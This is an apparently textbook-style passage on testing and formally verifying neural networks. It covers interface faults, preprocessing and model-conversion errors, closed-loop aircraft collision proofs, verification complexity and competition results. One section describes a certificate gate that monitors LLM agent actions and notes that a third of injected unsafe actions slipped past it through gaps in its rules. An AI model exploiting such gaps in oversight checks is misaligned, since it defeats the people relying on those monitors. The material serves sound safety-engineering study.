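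IEC's remaining level, which covers the conditions relevant to each call of a subroutine, is more useful for a camera. A covered lens produces a black frame, a low sun produces a nearly white one, and a stalled camera repeats the last frame. If the detector outputs "no pedestrian" for a black frame, the car may keep driving when it can't detect pedestrians, so the expected result is a fault report. IEC considers interface tests particularly important where the software has no built-in checks for incorrect values, and a bare neural network has none.

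Boundary-value analysis, a related technique, tests inputs at the edges of each class. For the torque limiter, these would be requests just below and above 0 and 400. The tests check that the program's boundaries match those in the specification, but a pedestrian detector's specification has no such boundaries between images. One table in TR 5469 lists the technique as applicable to AI, and another, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, adds that the input space can be difficult to cover adequately.

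IEC's advice to test zeros and empty lists transfers better. For example, some programs prepare an image by dividing its brightness values by their spread, which is zero for a uniformly black frame.

Interface testing suits interfaces with few variables or a clear structure. An image has a clear structure if the tester ignores its pixels and looks at its format: width, height, colour channel order, number format, value range, orientation and time of capture.

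### Bad values in robot messages

Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, describe five years of interface testing on 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries. Their tool intercepts messages between the parts of a running system and replaces chosen fields with values from a preset list of those likely to cause failures, such as infinity or the largest possible whole number. Everything else passes through unchanged, so the robot keeps moving and its control loops stay closed. This matters because 74 of the 133 bugs they could classify by the messages needed to trigger them appeared only if ordinary messages came before or after the bad one.

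In a study of more than 150 bugs from 11 projects, a single bad value in one field triggered 42% of the bugs. Checks on individual values would have prevented 58 bugs, and checks that values agree with each other (for example, that an array's stated size equals its width times its height) would have prevented 40. Only 14 would have got past both.

One vehicle compared its current speed with a limit. When the speed was NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0), the vehicle accelerated indefinitely, because every "greater than" comparison with NaN is false. A range check that rejects x if it is below the minimum or above the maximum lets NaN through for the same reason. Accepting x only if it lies between the two limits prevents this.

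A neural network can also turn a NaN input into output that looks normal. Every neuron in the first layer of an aircraft network adds up all five inputs, so one NaN makes all 50 sums NaN. If the programmer wrote the ReLU as "return z if z is greater than 0, otherwise return 0", all 50 neurons return 0, and the network gives the same advice whenever an input is NaN, whatever the encounter. The proofs about these networks do not cover this case, because NaN is not in any range of numbers.

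Developers tend to dismiss such inputs as implausible. One team did so when Hutchison and colleagues reported that a bad value could drive a robot's arm into its own base. A few weeks later the team triggered the bug by accident and seriously damaged the robot's gripping tool.

These numbers don't measure what share of all failures arises at interfaces, because the tool injects faults only there. Most of the systems were prototypes, and the bug counts don't separate learned parts from conventional ones. Crashes were the easiest symptom to detect, and crashes and hangs made up about 69% of the bugs. But for one system with a written safety specification, 64% of the bugs violated that specification without causing a crash or hang, so a tester watching only for crashes would have missed most of that system's bugs.

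### Valid numbers with the wrong meaning

Range checks can't catch a plausible number in the wrong unit. The aircraft networks expect speeds in feet per second. An aircraft flying at 600 knots covers 1,013 feet per second, but if the software passes on "600", the network treats the aircraft as much slower. Property 3, which rules out "clear of conflict" in a head-on approach, covers only speeds of at least 960 or 980 feet per second, so the proof no longer applies to the encounter. Unit errors in angles are worse. If 3 degrees is read as 3 radians, or 172 degrees, an intruder almost straight ahead is placed almost directly behind.

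A tester can find both errors by simulating one encounter and comparing the five numbers that reach the network with values calculated by hand.

The same problem occurs with images during preprocessing, the steps that turn a picture file into the numbers a network takes as input. *ML-EXray* (2021) lists four common faults: a different resizing method, colour channels in the wrong order, the wrong scale and the wrong orientation. If a network was trained on brightness values between −1 and 1, for example, but the program on the phone supplies values between 0 and 1, every value is still within the valid range, but black is now 0, which was mid-grey in training.

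Small discrepancies in image preprocessing can also affect accuracy. *MLModelScope* (2020) found that skipping the routine step of cropping to the centre of the picture changed accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5 percentage points. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that popular software libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values, and that accuracy drops when the decoder differs from the one used in training.

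Studies from 2026 show much larger effects. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) applied networks trained on hospital ultrasound to images from a cheap handheld probe. When the software squeezed each image into the required shape, the measured head circumference was too small in every case, by 49.45 mm on average, because a squashed head fits a smaller ellipse. Adding blank borders to preserve the proportions cut the error to 16.59 mm with the same networks and images. Most of the remaining error had other causes, since even the best preprocessing left a 6.9-fold gap between the two devices.

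*A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) describes a network that was trained on medical images of 64 by 64 pixels and tested on images enlarged to that size from 28 by 28. It scored 0.568 out of 1 across eleven tasks, and 0.733 after training on images enlarged the same way, though a check on image size would have passed in both cases.

The usual remedy is to share one preprocessing function across every use of the network, as in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026). Where that is impossible, a tester can run the same files through both versions of the preprocessing and compare the outputs, which requires neither labels nor running the network. Neither approach covers what happens inside the camera. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Cidon and colleagues, who found that 14–17%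 of images were classified differently on at least one phone model. Image compression and the camera's own processing were among the causes.

### Faults in converting the network

The network itself also crosses an interface. Developers usually train it in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, then convert it to a format the target device can run, often using ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) as an intermediate format.

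*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 resolved problem reports about the two main converters to ONNX. The converter crashed in 56% of them, and in 33% it produced a file in the right format that computed the wrong function. About three quarters of the faults arose in the step that replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent.

*Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) found such an error in the compiler ONNX-MLIR. One operation rearranges a small two-channel image, with values a, b, c, d in one channel and e, f, g, h in the other. ONNX requires the order a, e, b, f, c, g, d, h, but the compiled version returned a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h. The error is hard to notice because all eight values are correct and the output format is valid, but the next layer would have multiplied six of them by weights meant for other values.

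To estimate how often conversion changes a network's outputs, Jajal and colleagues converted real networks and 3,544 randomly generated ones. The outputs changed for 20 real networks and 320 generated ones, about a quarter of the generated networks that ran after conversion. Of those 320, 312 contained a sequence of operations that never occurred in a correctly converted network. Standard designs are therefore less risky to convert than unusual ones.

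Jajal and colleagues set the threshold for a mismatch at a difference of one ten-millionth in any output. Ordinary 32-bit numbers near 1 are only precise to about that amount, so some of the mismatches may be harmless rounding errors. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) instead counted changed decisions. Rane converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four current tools and compared their answers on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit numbers reproduced every decision, even though raw outputs differed by up to 0.0045, which is 45,000 times the earlier threshold.

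Results were much worse for 8-bit whole numbers, which many devices use to save time and memory. Ten of the 14 main 8-bit conversions of image classifiers failed Rane's test for unchanged accuracy, some by a wide margin. The other four passed but changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of the decisions. In one, the converted network corrected 102 of the original's errors and made 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. About a hundred other images went from one wrong answer to another.

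An accuracy test after conversion would approve this network, even though it may now miss a pedestrian that the original detected. Rane proposes comparing the two networks' decisions on the 200 images where the original was least confident. This check flagged all 40 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full image set, and none of the 27 exact 32-bit conversions. The same check on 200 random images caught 95% of the faulty conversions.

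The meaning of the output can also get lost. An 8-bit network stores a score as a whole number q from −128 to 127, and the receiving program has to calculate

score = scale × (q − zero point).

With a scale of 1/256 and a zero point of −128, q = 92 means a score of 0.86. Rane warns that a program that skips this conversion receives the raw code. If the program brakes for any score above 0.9, it will brake whenever q is at least 1, so its real threshold is about 0.5. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so a test of which class comes first would not detect the error.

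*Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports that two weeks of automated testing found 56 previously unknown bugs in two of these tools, TVM and ONNX Runtime. Developers had confirmed 42 of them. Successful conversion is therefore weak evidence on its own that the converted network works correctly. *AIPC* (2026) recommends automatically comparing its outputs with the original network's, because a converted network can load and run while returning only zeros.

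### Well-formed calls and wrong actions

When a language model calls a tool, it writes structured text with the tool's name and a value for each field. The developer describes the permitted calls in a schema. For a refund tool, the schema might require a six-character booking code, an amount between 0 and 500 euros, and a reason from a fixed list.

A program can check each call against the schema before passing it on. It can also prevent malformed calls. Before the model generates each token, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call and sets the probability of all others to zero. With this constrained output, every completed call fits the schema, so the share of well-formed calls no longer measures how good the model is. The constraint can also hide a problem. Without it, a model that lacks the booking code might write "unknown", but if the schema requires a six-character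 code, the model has to produce one anyway.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a 12-euro seat reservation on a 120-euro ticket.

| The model's call | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Refund "twelve" euros | Schema: the amount is not a number |
| Refund 1,200 euros | Schema: the amount exceeds 500 |
| Refund 12 euros on another customer's booking | A look-up in the booking system |
| Refund 120 euros on the right booking | None of these checks |

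The last call is well formed, the booking exists and belongs to the customer, and the amount doesn't exceed what the customer paid. The action is still wrong, but a checker can tell only by reading the conversation. Function-call tests address this by giving the model a request and comparing its call with one that a person has marked as correct. Such a test is no longer an interface test in IEC's sense, because it needs an oracle and a representative sample of requests, and it has to run the language model.

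Older systems have the same gap. In the track test where a car hit a pedestrian dummy, the detector missed the dummy for at least a second. An obstacle list with no pedestrian in it is a valid message, and the planning software has to accept such lists whenever the road is empty.

### Certificates at the boundary

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes bringing formal proof to these interfaces while leaving the language model unverified. Whenever the model's output takes a structured form, such as a tool call, a separate program has to produce a certificate, which is a proof that the output satisfies stated rules. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof and mark it as unfinished, so a certificate counts only if it has no such gaps. It must also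 rely on no undeclared assumptions.

The rules for actions are preconditions and postconditions, like those used to prove ordinary programs correct. A rule for deleting a file could require that the file is in the agent's own folder and that a backup exists. The model proposes the deletion, and a small checked program allows or blocks it. This is both an interface check and a form of runtime monitoring.

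In a trial on a test file system, this gate blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, short of the 95% target, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The gate blocked none of the legitimate actions that deleted or overwrote something. The other third of the unsafe actions got through because the written rules did not exclude them, so a proof that the gate applies its rules correctly would not have prevented this. Koomullil can use the log to find and add the missing conditions, though another set of attacks may exploit other omissions.

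Another certificate covers answers based on retrieved documents. Koomullil gives the example of a medical assistant that recommends a drug and reports 95% support for its claims, although the drug's label contradicts one of them. The proposed check sorts each claim by whether the documents support it, contradict it, do both or do neither, and blocks the answer if the weight of contradicted claims exceeds a threshold. On altered questions from the benchmark HotpotQA, it caught every planted contradiction with a false-block rate of 6.4%. A simpler check based on text similarity caught them all only at a false-block rate of 26.6%. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over several earlier versions of this trial, so the result needs repeating on new data.

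The certificate proves that the program added up the weights correctly and applied the threshold. Another learned component judges whether a document contradicts a claim, and the proof assumes that this judgement is correct. If that component overlooks the drug label, the certificate is still valid and the recommendation goes out. Koomullil acknowledges that the same happens when the model consistently repeats a false claim and a corrupted document supports it.

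## Whether there is a property worth proving

A proof about a medical AI assistant can be valid even when the assistant recommends a dangerous drug, because the proof covers the network's arithmetic and not the drug's effects. Critics of formal verification see the same gap in most proofs about neural networks. People want to know that a car detects every pedestrian, or that two aircraft never collide. If nobody can write that as a formula, researchers prove a substitute that they can write, and the proof is useful only to the extent that the substitute relates to safety.

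### The missing definition of a pedestrian

To specify the goal in TR 5469's example, detecting every pedestrian on the road, an engineer would have to define "pedestrian". "An upright figure with two moving legs" leaves out people in wheelchairs and anyone standing still, while a looser definition includes statues and posters. The engineer would have to translate even a perfect verbal definition into a formula about pixel brightness values.

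In a worked example of a car's camera system, the committee asks how to specify a pedestrian's appearance in an image. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, it answers by specifying how many images the data should contain, in which weather and on which types of road, and how people should label them. In a sample labelling policy, two people label each image independently and a third also labels a random 10%. Such rules can improve the training data, but they don't state which outputs are acceptable, so a verifier has no property to prove.

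Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, conclude that proof suits only well-specified systems, which engineers could also have programmed without machine learning. The aircraft networks are well specified because they imitate an existing table. The networks that interpret a car's cameras and laser scanners are not, because nobody can specify everything they have to recognise.

A safety requirement can be much simpler than a full description of correct behaviour. For example, proving that a torque limiter never allows more than 400 doesn't require knowing the best torque for every situation.

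Engineers can sometimes also get a precise requirement by giving the network a different task. In the committee's second worked example, a warehouse robot has to stop before it hits someone. Its network estimates the distance to whatever is visible at each point of the image, rather than detecting people, and ordinary software stops the motor if anything, including a wheelchair or a statue, is too close. An estimate is correct if it lies within a tolerance of the true distance, which a tester can measure. A verifier still has a problem because the true distance is a fact about the warehouse, and no formula derives it from brightness values.

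Testers also lack a specification, which they call the oracle problem, but they can have people judge one case at a time instead. This doesn't work when people don't know the answer either, for example with a system that learned its strategy by playing against other AI systems. The committee suggests comparing such a system with a well-tested alternative. It warns that if both systems learned from the same data, the comparison is unlikely to reveal situations missing from that data.

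### Four kinds of property, from most to least useful

Researchers have proved several kinds of property about networks. The table lists four, starting with the one closest to safety.

| Property | Example | How the system can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output rule for a controller | No "clear of conflict" when the intruder is dead ahead | It turns the wrong way |
| Monotonicity | Braking never weakens as an obstacle gets closer | It never brakes at all |
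| Robustness inside a generative model | Correct answer for every distance and light level that an image generator can draw | The generator never draws a wheelchair |
| Local robustness | Same answer for tiny changes to one photograph | The next photograph is a different one |

An input-output rule comes first because it names a hazard in physical quantities such as distance and speed.

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output, or if raising it never raises the output. The two-neuron network from the explanation of verifiers, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), is monotonic in x1. Raising x1 raises the inputs to both ReLUs, a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, and y is the sum of the two outputs. This proof covers all numbers, not just those in a box. The network is not monotonic in x2, since raising x2 from −1 to 0 with x1 = 0 lowers y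 from 1 to 0. For larger networks, a verifier can use two copies of the network to search for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. Monotonicity is an attractive property to verify because nobody has to know the correct output for any input.

For images, researchers can put a second network in front of the detector, a generative model g that turns a few numbers z into a picture. One number might set the distance to the car ahead, and others the light and the background. The verifier then treats f(g(z)) as a single network with a handful of inputs instead of 150,528, and the claim might become "for every distance between 10 and 20 metres, the estimate is right to within a metre". Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 competition that included a benchmark of this kind, cgan. The claim is about things an engineer cares about, but the generator is now part of the specification. The generator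 was also trained on photographs, so the proof doesn't cover anything missing from them, and it does cover any unrealistic pictures the generator produces.

Local robustness needs no second network, but it covers very little. Khlaaf and Ryan object that the regions around each photograph are arbitrary and that nobody can list all the photographs a camera will take, and they don't see which safety claim such a proof would support. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust around every picture of an empty road, even though it misses every pedestrian.

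The committee is less dismissive, and lists evaluating the "maximum safe radius" alongside ordinary tests for high-level requirements. This radius is the largest distance around an input within which the answer stays the same. Listing it with other tests seems right, because local robustness rules out only one real kind of failure, in which sensor noise or an attacker's tiny alteration flips a correct answer. It doesn't show how often the answer is correct.

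### Boxes that stand for sentences

The substitute is weaker still for text. Lawmakers have proposed requiring chatbots to admit they are not human when asked. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses this duty as an example because people can ask the question in endless ways. A verifier needs a continuous region of inputs, and no sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?".

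Researchers therefore work with embeddings, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should end up close together. The benchmark safeNLP, also part of the 2025 competition, uses lists of 30 numbers. Each case specifies a box, with one range for each number, and the verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the required answer everywhere in the box. This is an ordinary verification problem because there are few inputs and the network is small.

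It is hard to say what the proof means, because a box contains infinitely many points and very few of them correspond to a sentence. Nobody can invert the embedding to find out which ones do. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They estimate how useful a proved box is by generating new rephrasings of the original sentences and checking how many fall inside it.

Smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences. In 30 dimensions, halving every side leaves about a billionth of the volume. Larger boxes may include sentences with a different meaning. When the language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a box contains both sentences, a proof covering that box guarantees that the classifier will get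 the second one wrong.

The shape of the box also matters. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the rephrasings lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). An upright box around them has an area of 1, while a tilted box 1.41 long and 0.1 wide holds the same points in an area of 0.14. Casadio and colleagues built boxes around rephrasings and rotated them to fit. These boxes were easier to verify than regions of a fixed size around each sentence, and they contained more new rephrasings. The gain came partly from the boxes' size and partly from their shape. Training the classifier on points from such boxes improved the results further.

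This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The proof also doesn't cover the embedding step, in which a separate model, usually far larger than the classifier, computes the 30 numbers. If that model places a question about being human outside every box, the proof does not apply to that question.

### A true rule and a mid-air collision

Controllers have the best specifications, but even when a controller network provably satisfies its rule, the system can still be unsafe. The rule for a head-on approach held for 42 of the aircraft networks, but it concerns a single advisory. What happens next depends on how the aircraft turns, where the intruder is a second later, and what the network advises then. A controller forms a closed loop with the physical system it steers when it also reads back that system's state.

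Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the same 45 networks in closed loop. They assumed the most favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately. They defined a collision as the two aircraft being at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.

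A rounding step in front of the networks makes positions change in increments of 500 feet, speeds in increments of 100 feet per second and headings in increments of 1.5 degrees. Each network can then receive only a finite number of different inputs, so the verifier can run it on all of them, whatever the network's size or design.

Then they worked backwards from the collision, dividing all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small regions. For each region they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads there. They repeated this second by second. If no chain of earlier states reaches back to the starting distance of 60,760 feet, the rounded system is safe. If a chain does, they replay that flight on the original networks without rounding. If the replay ends safely, they make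 the rounding finer and search again.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided when the encounters were replayed with the original networks. In one case, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path and would have missed it, but the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The switch came as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

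Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two situations. With both aircraft at the same altitude, there were about 17 collisions per batch. With the altitude gap closing, there was about one collision in every fourteen batches. In the simulated collisions of this second type, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

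The same method can prove safety. When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, no chain reached the start, and the proof took 32 minutes. The proof applies to the system with the rounding step, so an operator would have to install that step to benefit. It also checks for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer between checks, and the danger zone is 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the starting regions, a standard technique, could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

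### What the tools could prove in 2026

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards from a box of possible states. They bound the network's output for the whole box, calculate which states the system could reach by the next control step, and repeat. If the resulting regions contain no unsafe state, the property holds.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 control tasks. The table shows half of them.

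| Task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | All four tools proved it |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set altitude within 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Keep a simple aeroplane model within limits for 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending (eight variants) | Proofs for three, violations for five |
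| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit for 40 s | No proof for the full range of starting speeds |
| Steady a pole on a moving cart within 8 s and hold it for 2 s | One proof, for 2.6% of the starting region |

In ten of the twelve tasks, at least one tool settled every case, although for the climbing aircraft the tools fixed the pilot's reactions in advance. This is a respectable record, and the violations are as useful as the proofs. But the tasks are small, with no controller exceeding a thousand neurons or 12 inputs, and the tools solved almost the same cases as in 2025.

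The proof for the car covers only cases where the gap starts at 79 to 100 metres, each car's speed varies by at most 0.2 metres per second, and the car ahead brakes with one fixed strength. It also assumes that the controller receives exact distances and speeds. In a real car, a camera or radar would have to supply them, and the proof does not address the problem of specifying perception.

Long tasks are hard to verify because the regions grow. If each step made the region 1% wider than necessary, it would be 1.6 times as wide as necessary after the quadrotor's 50 steps and 145 times as wide after the cart's 500.

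A Lyapunov function is a quantity, similar to energy, that falls at every step, so a verifier doesn't have to follow the whole motion. Suppose a controller always reduces a deviation x to at most 0.9 times its previous size. Then a deviation that starts below 1 in size stays below 1 forever, and the verifier only has to check a single step, for all x between −1 and 1. Finding a suitable quantity for a real machine is difficult, so researchers train a second network to produce a candidate, which they then verify. Kaulen and colleagues mention this as a use of α,β-CROWN.

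A closed-loop proof also depends on the description of the physical system. One of the four tools, immrax, assumed that controllers react continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and found that a pendulum controller violated its requirement. The other three tools had the controller react every 0.05 seconds and proved that it met the same requirement. Both results can be right because they describe different systems, so an engineer has to know which description matches the real one.

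### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

A closed-loop proof requires a description of how the aircraft fly and what counts as a collision, but not a definition of the right advisory for each moment. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the same approach for AI in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In Bak and Tran's study, the world model is the equations of flight, the specification is the 500-foot rule, and the verifier is the backward search.

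This addresses the problem of the wheelchair, because "the car does not hit a person" is a statement about positions that nobody has to translate into brightness values. The guarantee can also bound the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. But the difficulty is now in building the world model, which has to describe how people behave and how they look to a camera.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification fails at this point because a proof concerns symbols and is only as good as the match between those symbols and the world. Engineers on the Perseverance mission used a formal tool to check the landing computer for design errors, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. One analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions to software.

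Proof looks even harder for the threats that advocates most want to prevent, such as an AI system designing a virus. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Data on the body's starting state are also scarce, and a map of just one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Even if a buyer receives a proof about a DNA synthesis machine, they can't easily check that their machine is the one the proof describes.

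Steve Omohundro, who had made a similar proposal with the physicist Max Tegmark, accepted most of the specific points but concluded that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones so that proof is possible. He added that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everyday phenomena. Another participant in the debate answered that engineers use a different approximation for each job and need measurements to know which one works. Even for the pendulum, whose physics is centuries old, the verdict depended on an assumption about timing.

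A supporter of proof in ordinary software made a more useful distinction between proving that a program resists attack, which is feasible because the requirement concerns the program itself, and proving that it never harms anything else, which is far harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and the requirement would have to describe every such database. Asked about the proposal's scope, Omohundro described a narrower aim: software without security holes, sound cryptography, and verified hardware that limits what AI systems can run.

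Dickson granted that AI would help with proving but doubted that it would soon help with modelling. AI has since helped with proving on a scale that few people expected, and it now produces computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. The doubt about modelling still stands for biology, because a proof checker can't establish whether a model of the human body is accurate. The doubt is weaker for machines that engineers build from parts they understand.

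Some advocates would rather replace the network than verify it. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which a program extracted the algorithm from a network that had learned to add and rewrote it in Python. The researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. But unlike addition, "find every pedestrian" still has no specification. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety, partly because anyone who gave up generally capable AI for verified software would fall behind competitors.

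Dalrymple took the idea to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme has run since mid-2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

Both aims have changed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple said the agency dropped a planned machine-learning research team because frontier models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million for that work into tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Ammann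 now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann's reason is that AI is getting better at attacking computer systems, but the choice also fits the critics' arguments, because people can write down what secure software must never do. seL4, the verified core of an operating system, is a precedent. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Power grids and medical devices may follow, some of them with neural controllers. Ammann expects that trust will then rest on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme, which ends in late 2027, is funding tools that help people inspect them.

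## How far formal verification scales

Even with an agreed specification, a verifier has to finish in a reasonable time. No known method does so for every ReLU network, and there are good mathematical reasons to doubt that one exists. Many networks are far easier to verify than the worst case, but the only way to find out which ones is to measure.

### Why some networks are hard

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it quickly, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. No one has found such a method despite decades of searching.

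The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c" and "not a or b or c", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For the first clause it has the neuron

ReLU(c − a − b),

which returns 1 if a and b are false and c is true, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other seven. The neuron for the second clause is ReLU(a − b − c). The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if no clause is broken.

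Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat. Setting all three variables to 0.5 makes both neurons return 0, although "half true" is not a permitted answer. A second output therefore adds up

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all variables x. This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The question for the verifier is whether some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. The answer is yes exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

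Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and very simple specifications. Approximating the answer is also hard. Weng and colleagues showed in 2018 that, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly, no fast method can always estimate the size of the smallest harmful change to an input to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

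Results for transformers are worse. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a certain output. For idealised encoders the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. With fixed-width numbers, as on a real chip, an algorithm exists, but the problem can be NEXPTIME-hard, which makes it provably harder than any problem in NP. Local robustness is an easier question because it fixes the length of the text and allows only small changes.

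All of these theorems concern the worst possible network. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles in the way just described, with up to 100 variables and so up to 10^30 true/false assignments. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools settled all 100, with about 100 seconds for each. Verification can be hard in the worst case and still be quick on most cases people care about, and no theorem establishes how verification time grows for networks produced by ordinary training.

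### What bounds cannot do without splitting

The two-neuron example showed that intervals and linear relaxation can fail to prove true properties. The same happens with a network that computes the larger of two numbers, a and b, as a + ReLU(b − a). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 1, but intervals give an upper bound of 2. The linear relaxation from the earlier example gives an upper bound of 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 when a and b are both 1.

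Using a different ReLU network for the same function would not fix this. Baader and colleagues proved in 2023 that no ReLU network for a function of this kind gets exact bounds on every input box from a relaxation that treats each neuron separately, even the tightest such relaxation. A single split on whether b exceeds a does give the exact answer, so the limit applies only to bounding without splitting.

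A more encouraging theorem about intervals shows that a network can be replaced by another that behaves almost identically and for which plain intervals give nearly exact bounds. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the replacement is probably exponentially large. Mirman and colleagues also showed in 2021 that the theorem can't be strengthened to give exact bounds, because for any network that classifies just three points, intervals fail to prove some valid requirement about those points.

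*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman and colleagues, 2019) examined how much this matters in practice. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that any relaxation of single neurons could give. A large gap remained between the input changes that attacks could exploit and those that the bounds could rule out. Better slopes alone could not close this gap, and later progress came largely from splitting and from constraints that link several neurons.

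### The record in 2026

The main part of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases. α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. It settled 3,164 cases (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. A newcomer called vibecheck came second with 3,108, ahead of PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks, and NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. The benchmarks changed too much between the two years for the totals to measure progress.

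The 94% is also a poor guide to the chances of verifying any particular network. Almost a third of the cases come from safeNLP, the benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those cases. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight very different benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Proofs | Counter-examples | Share settled |
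|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | An energy-like quantity always falls | 68 | 12 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safe states lead only to safe states | 6 | 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Rules for the advice | 139 | 47 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same class if each colour value moves by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 123 of 200 |
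| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same class after small changes | 127 | 33 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same class after small changes | 139 | 38 | 177 of 200 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Estimated distance matches the requested one | 8 | 12 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Same class after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 of 18 |

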